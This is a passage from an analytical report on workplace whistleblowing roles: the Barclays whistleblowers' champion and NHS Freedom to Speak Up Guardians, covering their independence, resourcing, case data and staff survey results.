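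The UK regulators instead placed reporting conditions on the bank, with its agreement. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Written Notice* (2018) and Barclays' *Voluntary Application for Imposition of Requirements*, the bank had to report on each year from 2018 to 2020 by the following 31 March. The reports had to cover every whistleblowing case involving allegations against a senior manager or director, every attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower, and every allegation that the bank had retaliated against one. The bank also had to supply the whistleblowing team's own records for each case.

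Barclays had to report far more than the general rules demand, including allegations of retaliation even if it later settled the claim or the worker never sued.

The champion also now had to sign a statement each year that the information was complete and that the whistleblowing arrangements had complied with the rules, or else list the deficiencies. He had to confirm that directors and senior managers had done the whistleblowing training. The FCA's conditions required whoever signed to carry out all reasonable checks first. A person who must certify that a list of cases is complete has a strong personal reason to look for missing ones rather than wait for the annual report.

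Oddly, the conditions allowed the head of compliance or an executive director to sign if the champion was absent, and the wording did not exclude the chief executive. The signed statement did at least have to go to the champion for the whole Barclays group before it went to the regulators.

The Bank of England described these measures as the first of their kind for whistleblowing at a regulated firm. The regulators did not add them to the rules for other firms. The measures were due to lapse in 2021, once Barclays had submitted its third report.

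### The case for and against a non-executive

The Barclays case is a good argument for choosing a champion from outside management. The head of the whistleblowing team reported to the head of compliance, and both could advise Staley but not overrule him. An executive champion could not have overruled him either, but a non-executive champion sits on the board, which had real power over Staley. In 2017 the board investigated him and reported him to the regulators, and Barclays later took back part of his bonus.

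The regulators have not changed their minds about this. Responding to criticism of the Bank of England's position on financial incentives for whistleblowers, Sam Woods, the head of the PRA, wrote that the PRA could best achieve its aims through robust internal controls and "clear accountability for the protection of all whistleblowers at board level" (Woods, 2024). That explains why the PRA keeps the design, but it is not evidence that the design works.

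Respondents had already objected in 2015 that non-executives have little time. By 2022 the champion for the whole of Barclays was the chair of the board's audit committee. Combining the roles has some advantages, because an audit chair knows the bank's controls and deals regularly with its internal auditors. Barclays also supported its champions with periodic impartial reviews of the whistleblowing process. But a director who oversees a bank's accounts is unlikely to spend long on one whistleblower's file.

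Loyalty among directors is harder to assess. In April 2018, after the regulators had sent draft warning notices, Barclays announced that its board still had "unanimous confidence" in Staley and recommended his re-election. The champion was a director and so presumably agreed. This does not prove that loyalty distorted the directors' judgement, since the regulators had not found that Staley lacked integrity either, and the same directors had reported him. Even so, an employee with a complaint about the chief executive might well hesitate to trust a champion who had just publicly endorsed him.

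The Barclays case gives most support to the objection that champions depend on others for information. A champion mostly knows only what executives and their staff report, and in July 2016 even the whistleblowing team did not know that Staley had restarted the search. Spending more hours on the team's monthly reports or having greater independence of mind would not have helped, because a champion cannot challenge a decision without being told about it.

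The champion would have needed either a source of information outside the normal reports or a power that forced people to consult him. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had suggested such a power over decisions about a whistleblower's pay or job, and a bank could extend it to any attempt to trace an anonymous letter. The security department apparently took Staley's word that he had clearance. If it had needed written approval from Ashley, the champion, it would have had to ask him before sending the envelope to the United States.

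## How a concern moves through a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian

Unlike the champion at Barclays, who depended on other people's reports, a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian hears from workers directly. But Guardians usually have no seat on the board and no authority over the managers who would have to fix the problem. Most of their work is taking a concern to someone who has that authority, then asking what happened.

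### The duty to have a guardian

The bodies that pay for NHS care use the NHS Standard Contract to buy it from NHS trusts and other providers. The current terms, in *2026/27 NHS Standard Contract General Conditions (Full Length)* (2026) by NHS England, the health service's national body, require each provider to "at all times have in place one or more Freedom to Speak Up Guardians". Guardians must fulfil the role set out in the National Guardian's Office's guidance, which the contract still refers to although the office has closed.

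NHS England published these terms in a document that compares the old and new wording. The new wording appears to replace two duties that providers owed to the National Guardian's Office. A provider must now display its guardian's name and job title on its website, as well as give them to the body that buys its services. It must also co-operate with NHS England on whistleblowing concerns and act promptly on NHS England's decisions. As in finance, employment contracts and settlement agreements may not stop a worker from speaking up. But workers are not parties to the Standard Contract, so a nurse whose employer had no guardian would presumably have to complain to the buyer or a regulator.

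On 6 March 2026 there were 1,519 registered guardians in 820 organisations, according to the last annual report from the National Guardian's Office, *Annual Report April 2025* (2026). In 2017 there were about 200, all in NHS trusts. NHS trusts now have 417 of the guardians, and most of the others work for independent providers, general practices and other primary care, or hospices.

### First contact and the worker's choices

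Employees, agency staff, students, volunteers, contractors and former workers can all go to a guardian. Under NHS England's *Freedom to Speak Up policy for the NHS* (2022), the minimum standard for organisations that provide NHS care, they can raise anything that gets in the way of patient care or affects their working life, which is much broader than a protected disclosure. Henrietta Hughes, the National Guardian from 2016 to 2021, describes guardians in *Developing a network of Freedom to Speak Up Guardians to support workers* (2021) as an additional route for workers who don't trust the usual ones or whose concern has already been blocked or ignored.

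Some workers reach the guardian through a colleague. Many NHS organisations have volunteers called champions or ambassadors, who publicise the guardian's role and help people make contact. Unlike the whistleblowers' champion in a bank, they are ordinary members of staff with no oversight duties. They are not allowed to handle cases, according to a 2022 guide for NHS leaders, *Freedom to Speak Up*, which has the same title as Francis's review. The Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust has 16 of these volunteers for a workforce of more than 17,000. Its guardians say the volunteer in estates and facilities brought out concerns among porters that had previously gone unnoticed.

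Suppose the nurse in the earlier example works nights on a 28-bed ward. The ward should have three registered nurses at night, but on 11 of the past 30 nights it had two. On one of those nights a patient fell and lay on the floor for 40 minutes before anyone noticed. The nurse has raised the problem with the ward manager twice, and he replied that every ward was short of staff. In early March she rings the guardian.

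The guardian thanks her, listens, and asks enough questions to understand the problem. The guardian can also explain her options and tell her where to find support for her wellbeing. The guardian does not decide whether her concern would legally count as a protected disclosure. For advice on that, the national policy refers workers to a lawyer or to Protect, a whistleblowing charity.

She then has to choose how to speak up:

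- If she speaks openly, the guardian can give her name to anyone involved in the response.
- If she speaks confidentially, the guardian knows who she is but may not pass her name on without her consent, unless the law requires it.
- If she stays anonymous, even the guardian does not know her name, and may be unable to support her.

She chooses to speak confidentially. A sensible guardian would warn her that the ward manager may still guess who raised the concern, because she has already complained to him twice.

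They also agree on what she wants and what the guardian may share. She wants a third nurse on every night shift, and she does not want the ward manager disciplined. The guardian could help her raise the matter with someone more senior or suggest a mediated conversation with the ward manager, but she would rather the guardian took it up for her. The guardian can agree to that, but cannot promise that she will get the third nurse or that nobody will be disciplined.

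### Passing the concern on

The guardian must now find somebody who can act. The ward manager cannot create nursing posts, so the guardian writes to the head of nursing for that division of the hospital, who controls the staffing budget. The message gives the dates of the short-staffed nights and describes the fall, but leaves out the nurse's name. If the concern had been about fraud, the guardian would have sent it to the counter-fraud team.

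The guardian doesn't investigate whether the ward is unsafe. The Care Quality Commission (2024), which inspects health and care providers in England and has its own guardians, tells its staff that guardians do not investigate concerns. Under the national policy, any investigator must be suitably trained and independent, and may come from another part of the organisation or from outside it. The guardian doesn't decide what to do about the findings either, because that is up to managers and ultimately the board.

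There are good reasons for these limits. A guardian who had ruled that a ward was safe could hardly keep supporting a nurse who still believed it was unsafe, and after a ruling against one manager, the next would probably be less willing to talk. Guardians also come from many occupations, including the chaplaincy, and not all of them could judge a nursing rota. But because of these limits, a guardian can question a manager's poor answer but has no findings to set against it.

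Human resources (HR) and the trade unions do work that the guardian cannot. HR handles grievances and many complaints about bullying. The guardian can refer a worker to HR but has no say in the result. A union representative can take the worker's side in a dispute, while the guardian has to stay impartial. NHSBT, the NHS blood and transplant service, tells staff they can ask a union representative for advice or support at any stage. The nurse would be wise to do so if her employer began disciplinary action against her.

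After passing the concern on, the guardian has to follow up to get a response. If there is an investigation, the employer must tell the worker how long it should take and agree with her how to keep her informed, but the national policy sets no deadline in days. The 2022 *Freedom to Speak Up* guide lists long delays among the signs that an organisation's arrangements are not working well. The guardian can ask the head of nursing to reply by a certain date, and ask again if she doesn't, but cannot order her to reply.

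### Getting past a blocked manager

When a manager does not respond, the guardian can take the concern to someone more senior. NHS England (2020), in a policy for its own staff, describes the guardian as having access to anyone in the organisation. The guardian usually goes next to the executive lead, the executive director responsible for the speaking-up arrangements. This director can normally get a reply from a manager who has ignored the guardian. The director is also accountable for how the organisation recruited the guardian and whether the guardian has enough time for the role.

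But executive leads have other jobs, and a concern may be about one of those. Shropshire Community Health NHS Trust gave the role to its director of nursing, workforce and clinical delivery. Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust's *Freedom to Speak Up policy for the NHS* names the chief people officer, who runs HR. A guardian at the Shropshire trust who took a complaint about night staffing to the executive lead would be taking it to the director in charge of nursing.

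The guardian can turn instead to the non-executive lead, the nearest NHS equivalent of a bank's whistleblowers' champion. This director mainly supports the guardian by checking that investigations are rigorous, helping to escalate concerns, and challenging the most senior people about their own behaviour. HSJ, a health-service journal, reported in about 2021 that 81.9 per cent of guardians surveyed had direct access to the non-executive lead, down from 87.7 per cent in 2020.

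Some guardians have also needed outside advice. The National Guardian's Office took 184 support calls in its last full year. Over a third came from guardians who wanted help with the role itself, often because their leaders gave them too little backing or time. Another 29.5 per cent were about particular cases.

A concern about the chief executive is harder to handle, because the executive lead, the head of HR and every other manager answer to the chief executive. NHS England's *Freedom to Speak Up development and support* encourages guardians to seek support from board members, including the chair or the senior independent director, a non-executive whom people can approach when the chair is unsuitable. The national policy has no separate procedure for such a case, so it is up to the guardian to keep the concern away from the executives. That may take some care where guardians meet the chief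 executive regularly, as the NHS Counter Fraud Authority expects them to. A guardian who discussed open cases at those meetings could repeat Barclays' mistake of briefing the person accused.

The guardian or the worker can also take the concern outside the organisation, to the Care Quality Commission if it is about the quality and safety of care, or to NHS England if it is about how an NHS trust is run. A worker with good reason to avoid the internal routes can do this from the start. NHS England may investigate the concern itself or ask the employer to investigate, usually under NHS England's oversight. An investigation by the employer would not reassure a worker who had complained about its chief executive. Neither body takes up individual employment matters, such as one worker's complaint of bullying.

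### Feedback, detriment and the record

Once managers have responded, the guardian makes sure the worker hears what they did. Wherever possible, the employer should share the full investigation report with her, though other people's confidentiality may prevent her from learning even the outcome. The guardian also asks her what she thought of the process.

Detriment may come much later, and the 2022 *Freedom to Speak Up* guide defines it to include unintended harm. The national policy commits the employer to keeping in touch with the worker, but does not require it to ask about detriment on any particular date. A careful guardian will therefore schedule a date to ask.

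If the worker reports detriment, the guardian opens a new case, even when the first is still open. NHS England's *Freedom to Speak Up data collection* tells guardians to record detriment according to the worker's perception. The guardian has no power to rule on whether the treatment was unfair, or to reverse it. The worker's manager or someone more independent should look into it, though the manager is an odd choice because they will often be the person accused. The worker can also use the formal grievance procedure. The 2022 guide says a senior person, such as the non-executive lead, should ideally see any grievance that alleges detriment.

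Guidance on the National Guardian's Office's *Recruitment framework* page requires guardians to record every case that workers bring to them. The nurse's case counts as a patient safety case as soon as she says she believes patients are at risk, before anyone has checked. It may also count as a worker safety or wellbeing case. The totals therefore reflect what workers told guardians, which may differ from what investigators later found. Guardians used to send these figures to the national office, but NHS trusts must now submit them to NHS England, according to NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*.

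The guardian also reports to the board, at least twice a year under the 2022 guide but only annually under the national policy. The report covers the number and types of cases, the groups of staff who are not speaking up, the level of detriment, and what has changed because of people's concerns. It ends with recommendations, which the board can reject. The guardian writes and presents the report, and the executive lead may help with house style but must not distort the content. The report must not reveal who spoke up, so the nurse's ward might appear only as part of a general concern about staffing.

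### The night-staffing case, resolved and stalled

Suppose first that the head of nursing replies to the guardian within a week. She compares the planned number of nurses with the actual number for each night. The hospital should already have these figures, because the Standard Contract requires providers to compare planned and actual clinical staffing shift by shift. The figures match the nurse's count. The head of nursing brings in agency nurses at once and closes four beds until two new nurses start in May. The hospital tells the body that buys its services about the risk, as the contract also requires when the comparison raises a material concern about safety.

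The guardian rings the nurse in late March to tell her what has happened, and again in July to ask whether anyone has treated her worse since. Nobody has, and the ward has had three nurses every night since April. The next report to the board describes the change and the head of nursing's plan to prevent another shortage.

Now suppose the head of nursing takes three weeks to reply that the ward met its staffing plan on average over the month. The average includes the day shifts, which were fully staffed or better. The guardian points out that this does not answer a complaint about nights, and gets no reply. The executive lead, who is also the director of nursing and approved the ward's budget, considers the matter closed. In May the guardian goes to the non-executive lead, who asks the director of nursing for an assurance, receives the same monthly average and accepts it.

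By then the ward manager has worked out who complained and has put the nurse on four weekends in a row. The guardian records a second case, for detriment, and tells the nurse about the grievance procedure and her union. The next board report mentions night staffing among several themes and recommends a review, but the board does not order one. The nurse or the guardian can still report the staffing problem to the Care Quality Commission, but the Commission cannot do anything about the nurse's shifts.

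The guardian sends the same message in both versions. The difference is whether the head of nursing looks at the figures for each night or relies on the average, and the guardian has no control over that decision. In the stalled version, the non-executive lead could have put this right in May by asking for the nightly figures or an independent investigator. A director of nursing can ignore a guardian's email for months, but would find it much harder to refuse a board member's request for one page of numbers.

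## How independent the guardians proved

In the stalled version of the night-staffing case, the guardian had to keep pressing a director who had stopped replying. That takes time, and it takes some nerve because the guardian works for the same employer and may need the same people to approve a budget. Francis wanted guardians to act independently, but he let the chief executive appoint them and the board decide most of the rest. Jones and colleagues provide the fullest evidence of what boards did with that freedom.

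### The main study

Jones and colleagues did their fieldwork between 2018 and 2020, when the role was still new, and published the results in August 2022. They began by reviewing 34 papers on attempts to help health workers speak up, and concluded that even well-designed training often did little to overcome workplace hierarchies. They then interviewed 87 guardians by telephone, 64 from acute hospital trusts and 23 from mental health trusts. These guardians covered a little under half of the NHS trusts of those two types.

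Next, the researchers chose six NHS trusts as case studies and shadowed the guardians at each for three months. They held 109 interviews at the trusts with guardians, chief executives, other board members, union representatives, and workers who had and had not used the guardian. They spent about 240 hours observing meetings and other guardian work, but withdrew if a worker seemed to be approaching with a concern. They also interviewed seven people from national bodies and other organisations with an interest in the role.

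Jones and colleagues did not measure whether guardians made patients safer. They relied largely on what people told them, and they warn that their interviewees may have been unusually well disposed to the role or have given the answers that sounded best. Of the 255 guardians they contacted, 87 took part, and the case-study organisations all volunteered. Seven other organisations showed interest but dropped out, either citing pressure of work or after talking to senior colleagues. These biases would mostly make the role look better than it was, although a guardian who wants more hours also has a reason to complain of having too few. The facts about hours and recruitment are less open to either problem and are probably the most reliable part of the study.

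### How guardians got the job

Of the 87 guardians, 54 got the job through a formal competition that ended in an interview. One called it the toughest interview they had ever had. The other 33 were appointed through a closed or informal process, often after a senior manager or board member approached them. One guardian submitted an expression of interest at the trust secretary's suggestion, met the secretary and the chair, and received an offer. A new director of nursing learned on her second day at work that she was the guardian. None of the guardians who learned of their appointment this way got any time for the role.

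Managers who chose guardians informally often approached people who already handled patient complaints or staff liaison, because they were used to confidential conversations and to raising problems with senior people. Some were probably very good at the job, and informal selection doesn't prove that a guardian was compliant. But a worker with a complaint about a senior manager will not be reassured to learn that the same manager picked the guardian.

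Some NHS trusts asked their staff what kind of guardian they wanted. In every case, staff chose a full-time post, advertised externally and filled after a formal interview, and an external candidate got the job. Trusts that consult staff on this may already be more open than most, but these choices are the study's clearest sign of what workers regard as independent.

Closed selection may also narrow the range of people who become guardians. Chief executives and chairs often help choose them, and only 8 per cent of these leaders came from ethnic minorities, compared with 19 per cent of the workforce. Jones and colleagues cite research suggesting that managers tend to sponsor people like themselves. Most of the guardians they interviewed were white women aged 45 to 64. The researchers found no pattern in how NHS trusts recruited by size, type or inspection rating. A trust that the Care Quality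 Commission rated outstanding and another that it rated inadequate both used closed processes.

### How much time they had

Half of the guardians, 44 of the 87, had one day a week or less for the role, and some had no time for it. Only 11 worked full time. Fifty-nine were adjunct guardians, who did the role alongside another job such as radiographer, specialist nurse or HR practitioner. The other 28 were stand-alone guardians, with no other job in the organisation. Some guardians were junior professionals earning £25,000 to £30,000 and others were very senior managers earning more than £100,000, though about half were middle managers.

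Jones and colleagues asked each guardian whether they could do what the role required in the time they had.

| Time for the role each week | Guardians | Fully or mostly able to do it | Partly able or not able |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 day | 44 | 24 | 20 |
| 2–3 days | 28 | 16 | 12 |
| 4–5 days | 15 | 12 | 3 |

These answers are surprisingly positive, and the researchers suspected that some guardians were reluctant to admit that they could not do the job. One guardian with no allotted time reported being fully able to do it and having no difficulty with time. Either very few workers came forward there or the guardian took a narrow view of the role. Guardians with two or three days a week were hardly more confident than those with one day or less. Only the small group with four or five days seemed clearly more confident.

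Many guardians took the time they needed from elsewhere. Stand-alone guardians worked unpaid hours, and two were paid for three days a week but worked about four. Adjunct guardians borrowed time from their other job, which the researchers call "flexing". One had four hours a week but described cases that took days, during which colleagues covered the clinical work. Another was resigning because the clinical job had to come first. A third complained of doing two jobs badly.

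A lack of time affects guardians' independence as well as their workload. A guardian who does the role alongside another job and needs an extra afternoon for it depends on the goodwill of a line manager with a department to run. If the concern is about that department, the manager can make it very hard to pursue without refusing anything, and perhaps without meaning to. Independence is also harder for a guardian who works in HR, because many of the complaints guardians receive are about bullying, which HR may already be handling.

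The adjunct arrangement has some advantages, though. One guardian who also advised on equality saw incident reports and bullying complaints that a guardian might not otherwise see, and used them to find the departments with problems. Guardians who were also clinicians found that their background gave them credibility when a concern was clinical. A very senior guardian easily got replies from managers who ignored more junior guardians, but knew that some staff thought a person of that rank too senior to approach.

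### Guardians who hid the role

Some guardians limited their workload by making sure few people knew about them. One, at a medium-sized acute hospital organisation, had no time for the role and had not tried to advertise it, because they could not have dealt with the concerns that followed. Others publicised the role only during quiet spells. All the guardians put receiving and responding to concerns first. When time ran short, they dropped the tasks meant to make speaking up normal, such as visiting wards, meeting staff groups and learning from past cases.

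A worker who takes the risk of approaching a guardian and then hears nothing for two months may be worse off than one who never knew the guardian existed. But hiding the role to avoid such delays rations access to guardians, and it probably harms most the people with the fewest contacts, such as night staff and recent arrivals from abroad.

Keeping quiet about the role also hides the shortage of time from the board. Senior managers told one guardian to expect one or two concerns a year, but the real number was very different. Had that guardian not publicised the role, the managers' guess might have looked about right, and the board would have seen no reason to provide more time. A low number of cases may therefore mean that the guardian has too little time, rather than that the organisation has few problems.

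Guardians with too little time also have weaker arguments. One who had two and a half days a week got only a "snapshot", and often knew there was more to a case than there was time to explore. Guardians did not compare complaints with incident reports and sickness absence on the same ward. Without that comparison, a director can much more easily dismiss one nurse's complaint about night staffing as a bad month.

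### Money, rooms and strain

One guardian had about £4,000 a year for publicity materials and events, and valued being able to spend it without asking anyone. Another thought a small budget of their own created a healthy distance from their line manager. Guardians without a budget had to ask for each item. One waited months for the code needed to get leaflets printed, and another quietly used money from the budget of their other job.

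Many guardians had no private room to meet workers in, so they used coffee shops, corridors, libraries and car parks, where anyone might notice who was talking to the guardian. One guardian listened to a worker's concern outside in the rain, and counted this among the final reasons for resigning. Another turned down an office on the executive corridor because no junior member of staff would go there to complain.

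The work was often lonely. Callers were usually in distress, and guardians couldn't discuss cases with colleagues because of confidentiality. One guardian would have left about a year earlier without a therapist provided by the employer. Others described migraines and sleeplessness, and many felt that neither their employer nor the National Guardian's Office gave them enough support. Other staff had isolated and bullied one guardian, who had acquired a reputation as a troublemaker and no longer felt able to continue. As the guardian, this person could hardly use the channel that other staff had for raising such problems.

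Jones and colleagues call most of the guardians they interviewed "destitute" in organisational terms. Most boards chose to invest very little in the role, though some may have done so out of haste rather than hostility.

One guardian called the introduction of the role a knee-jerk reaction, well-intentioned but without enough thought behind it. The good intentions made little difference to guardians' independence.

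### Insiders and outsiders

The six case studies bear more directly on independence. Jones and colleagues compared each NHS trust's decisions with the national job description, using the names of American state capitals as pseudonyms for the trusts. Olympia organised the guardian role well and gave priority to independence. At Concord, people lacked guidance, were unclear about what the role was and came into conflict over it.

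The researchers also considered whether each guardian service was an insider or an outsider in its organisation, and how far it depended on others. Independence may not be enough to make the role work, even if an outsider might be expected to have more of it. Providence changed its speaking-up arrangements repeatedly between 2013 and 2018, and its new guardian role developed through relationships with colleagues as well as independence from them.

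Guardians need other people's help with almost everything, such as finding out who controls a budget or getting staffing figures. An insider can often get this help from people they know, but an outsider without friends or clear authority may have to wait for it from the managers whose conduct is in question. Such an outsider has no old loyalties but still depends on those managers for information, as the champion at Barclays did. Hiring from outside is therefore unlikely to be enough to make a guardian independent.

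### The recommended minimum, and what changed

The study led to recommended minimum requirements for the role. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), which funded the study, lists them as a full-time post, a budget, a workspace, dedicated mental health support and a standard system for reporting concerns. It adds that guardians could be more effective if clear policies set out who must respond to a concern and by when. In the night-staffing case, a deadline for the head of nursing's reply might help the nurse more than extra hours for the guardian.

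A full-time post would remove the conflict between two jobs and most of the reasons for hiding the role. It might be hard to justify in the smallest organisations, and nearly half of the guardians interviewed worked in ones with fewer than 5,000 staff. It would also make the guardian's whole salary depend on the role. An adjunct guardian who falls out with the chief executive can return to their other job, such as radiography, but a full-time guardian may have no job to return to. The recommendation should therefore include some protection against removal.

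NIHR reports that the National Guardian's Office changed its guidance because of the findings. But guardians who answered the office's survey in May and June 2025 still complained of too little protected time and inadequate funding, workspace and communications support (National Guardian's Office, *Nine out of ten guardians would recommend role to others*, 2025). Many thought that the recommended minimum pay grade, Band 7, undervalued the role. They also wanted stronger authority to challenge poor practice.

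Nine in ten respondents would recommend the role, and many found it rewarding. Guardians who had already resigned were presumably not surveyed, which makes these results less reassuring. Guardians could also enjoy the role while lacking the means to do it properly.

Gowpen's wellbeing survey, conducted before the National Guardian's Office closed, had similarly mixed results. Guardians felt privileged to do the work, but many were exhausted and disillusioned about whether their organisations would hold anyone to account. They often called the role "lonely" and "vulnerable". Gowpen recommended supervision from outside the organisation, arguing that manager check-ins and staff assistance programmes do not give guardians enough independence or safety. It also proposed a national professional framework with a code of ethics, registration and accredited training. Registration might help guardians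 resist pressure, since they could refuse an improper request by citing a code that their employer did not write.

### Guardians employed by an outside company

Some NHS organisations buy the service from an outside company instead of employing a guardian. The largest set of figures on this arrangement comes from *Turning data into intelligence* (Parkinson, 2024), a report by the Guardian Service Ltd. The company had 23 clients at the end of 2023–24, with over 200,000 workers between them, and recorded 2,665 cases that year. Parkinson is the company's director of strategy and business development, and the report is partly addressed to potential buyers, so its claims about independence warrant some caution.

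The arrangement addresses several problems that Jones and colleagues found. The company's guardians have no second job or line manager in the hospital, and they don't depend on its chief executive for promotion. Workers can reach a guardian at any hour. The company also agrees with each client in advance how guardians will escalate concerns, including out of hours. Such an agreement could give an outsider some of the access that an insider gets by knowing people.

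Parkinson's main evidence is that in 37 per cent of cases, workers named impartial support as a main reason for contacting the guardian. This shows that many workers want impartiality, but not that they get more of it from an outside company. Nobody collects this information nationally, so the figure cannot be compared with one for guardians employed directly by NHS trusts. Workers stayed anonymous in 8 per cent of the company's cases, compared with 9.5 per cent nationally. The gap might be larger if workers felt far safer with an outside guardian, although anonymity is only a rough guide to how safe people feel.

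The figures also do not show whether managers were more likely to act. The company's guardians escalated 44 per cent of cases. In the rest, the worker may have used the guardian's advice to settle the matter with a line manager, or may have given up. Parkinson acknowledges that too little national data exists on what happens to such cases.

An outside company also has a reason to please the employer, which chooses the guardian, pays for the service and can decline to renew it. A guardian who repeatedly embarrasses a chief executive could lose the company a client. Still, the arrangement reduces the guardian's personal risk, because a company with 22 other clients can bear that loss more easily than an employee can bear losing a job.

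### The Countess of Chester Hospital

The public inquiry into events at the Countess of Chester Hospital examined what happens when leaders do not want to hear a concern. Lucy Letby, a nurse on the hospital's neonatal unit, is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. Her lawyers dispute the convictions and have asked the Criminal Cases Review Commission to refer them back to the Court of Appeal. The inquiry did not re-examine her guilt.

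The Thirlwall Inquiry (2025) received written evidence about the Freedom to Speak Up system, including a statement from Jayne Chidgey-Clark, then the National Guardian. The inquiry's *The Report* (2026) has a chapter named after the Speak Out Safely policy. Consultant paediatricians had repeatedly raised credible concerns, but senior managers' worries about the hospital's reputation contributed to a long delay before anyone contacted the police in May 2017. According to Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*, the inquiry found that the hospital had not properly used the policy and had left the consultants exposed to recrimination. It also found that many guardians across the country lack enough protected time.

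Channel 4 News' *How Lucy Letby’s hospital could have prevented some baby deaths* reports that Letby brought a formal grievance, which led to an investigation of the clinicians who had raised concerns, and that three consultants were told to apologise to her.

None of this is a fair test of the guardian role. Suspicions arose after a baby's death in October 2015, a year before NHS trusts had to introduce guardians. A guardian could at most have helped with the later stages, including part of the grievance, which ran from September 2016 to January 2017. The findings are about how managers and the board acted and do not establish that a guardian would have changed the outcome.

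They do suggest that a guardian's independence may achieve little on its own. The consultants were senior doctors who could speak to the executives directly, yet the executives failed to act. A guardian would have taken the same concerns to the same executives, with less medical authority and no say in the grievance. The board could have overruled the executives, but it did not routinely receive information about neonatal deaths in 2015–16. A guardian would therefore have needed direct access to a non-executive director willing to ask for the figures.

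## Whether staff had confidence in the roles

A speak-up role is of little use unless workers know about it, feel safe using it, expect something to happen if they do, and come to no harm afterwards. These conditions don't always occur together. For example, a nurse may trust her guardian completely but expect her managers to do nothing.

The number of cases brought to guardians shows how many people used the role, but it depends at once on whether staff knew about the role, felt safe using it and expected action. The annual NHS Staff Survey is a better measure of the last two, because it has separate questions on each for all staff. Evidence on what happens after people speak up comes mainly from recorded detriment and from feedback by people who used a guardian. Awareness is the least well measured. The National Guardian's Office counted 154,893 views of the web page where workers can look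 up their guardian in its last annual report, but the visitors may have included managers and guardians as well as workers with a concern. There is much less evidence of any kind on champions in finance.

### The cases brought to guardians

Guardians have recorded almost 210,000 cases since national figures began, according to the annual figures in *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (National Guardian's Office, 2026).

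| Year | Cases | Anonymous | Patient safety or quality | Bullying or harassment | Inappropriate attitudes or behaviour | Perceived detriment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 | 17.7% | 32.0% | 45.2% | – | 5.1% |
| 2018/19 | 12,244 | 12.2% | 28.8% | 40.6% | – | 4.6% |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 | 12.6% | 23.0% | 35.9% | – | 3.4% |
| 2020/21 | 20,388 | 11.7% | 18.0% | 30.1% | – | 3.1% |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 | 10.4% | 18.8% | 31.8% | – | 4.2% |
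| 2022/23 | 25,209 | 9.4% | 19.4% | 21.8% | 30.2% | 4.0% |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 | 9.5% | 18.7% | 19.8% | 38.5% | 4.0% |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 | 11.6% | 17.8% | 18.4% | 39.7% | 2.9% |
| 2025/26 | 37,770 | 12.4% | 17.5% | 17.2% | 41.3% | 2.9% |

One case can count under several headings, so the shares do not add up to 100 per cent.

Cases rose more than fivefold in eight years, with a pause in 2021/22 and a fall of 1 per cent in the latest year. The spread of guardians to hospices, general practices and other organisations accounts for only a small part of the rise. Cases in NHS trusts rose from 15,089 in 2019/20 to 33,609 in 2025/26, while those elsewhere rose from 167 to 4,161.

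The share of cases involving patient safety has fallen from about a third to about a sixth, although the number of these cases nearly tripled, from 2,266 to 6,618. Guardians now hear more concerns about how colleagues treat each other than about patient safety.

The total number of cases is probably a better guide than the breakdown by category, but neither is precise. The share of cases involving bullying and harassment fell by ten percentage points in 2022/23, when guardians began using the new category of inappropriate attitudes and behaviours. *Highest numbers of speaking up cases raised with Freedom to Speak Up*, a press release from the National Guardian's Office, attributes the fall at least partly to that change. Worker safety or wellbeing, another recent category, grew from 27.6 per cent of cases in 2022/23 to 40.7 per cent in 2025/26. Parkinson suspects that guardians overuse it,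 because his company put only 7 per cent of its 2023–24 cases there, compared with 32 per cent nationally. He also cites Jones and colleagues' finding that some guardians counted every contact while others left out concerns that needed only signposting.

The share of cases raised anonymously fell until 2022/23 and has since risen by three percentage points. The number of anonymous cases nearly doubled over those three years, from 2,366 to 4,665. This is discouraging, although introducing an online form may also increase anonymous reports.

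### Why a rising count is ambiguous

The number of cases equals the number of problems multiplied by the share of them that workers bring to the guardian. Take an invented hospital where staff come across 400 problems worth raising in a year. They bring one in ten to the guardian, who records 40 cases. The following year the guardian records 80. At least three different things could have happened:

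| | Problems | Share brought to the guardian | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Second year, if confidence grew | 400 | 20% | 80 |
| Second year, if conditions worsened | 800 | 10% | 80 |
| Second year, if conditions worsened and confidence fell | 1,000 | 8% | 80 |

The board sees 80 cases in each of these scenarios. In the last one, the hospital is much more dangerous and its staff are more frightened, yet the guardian's figures have doubled. The share can also rise without staff becoming more confident, because workers may have given up on going to their line manager, or the guardian may have more hours and visit more wards.

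To tell these apart, the hospital would need an estimate of its problems that doesn't depend on anyone coming forward. Shift staffing and sickness absence figures would help. A confidential survey would help more if it asked staff whether they had seen something wrong in the past year, whether they raised it, with whom, and what happened next. The hospital should also count the concerns that reach line managers, human resources and the unions, since the guardian's extra cases may have come from there.

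The annual NHS Staff Survey (2026) provides some of this information nationally. The share of staff who said they had experienced harassment, bullying or abuse at work from managers fell from 11.10 per cent in 2022 to 9.11 per cent in 2025, and the share who had experienced it from other colleagues fell from 18.76 to 17.01 per cent. Over roughly the same period, guardians' cases about attitudes and behaviour doubled, from 7,608 to 15,602. Part of that increase may reflect guardians getting used to a new category, but it looks much more like workers coming forward more often than like behaviour getting worse. The share of staff who said that someone had reported the harassment or abuse they experienced, including abuse by patients, also reached a five-year high.

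In 2021, 67.72 per cent of staff would have been happy with their organisation's standard of care if a friend or relative needed treatment. By 2025 the share had fallen to 62.84 per cent, while patient safety cases had risen from 3,838 in 2021/22 to 6,618. Worse conditions may well account for some of the increase.

### What NHS staff expect when they speak up

Four of the survey's questions are about raising concerns. The 2025 survey ran from September to November, and 751,088 staff at all 206 NHS trusts responded, a response rate of 49 per cent. The figures are the percentages who agreed or strongly agreed.

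| Statement, in brief | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice | 75.17 | 72.07 | 71.47 | 71.56 | 71.10 |
| My organisation would address my concern about clinical practice | 59.52 | 56.75 | 56.86 | 56.82 | 55.49 |
| I feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns me | 62.08 | 61.54 | 62.35 | 61.83 | 60.29 |
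| My organisation would address whatever I spoke up about | 49.77 | 48.66 | 50.06 | 49.51 | 47.59 |

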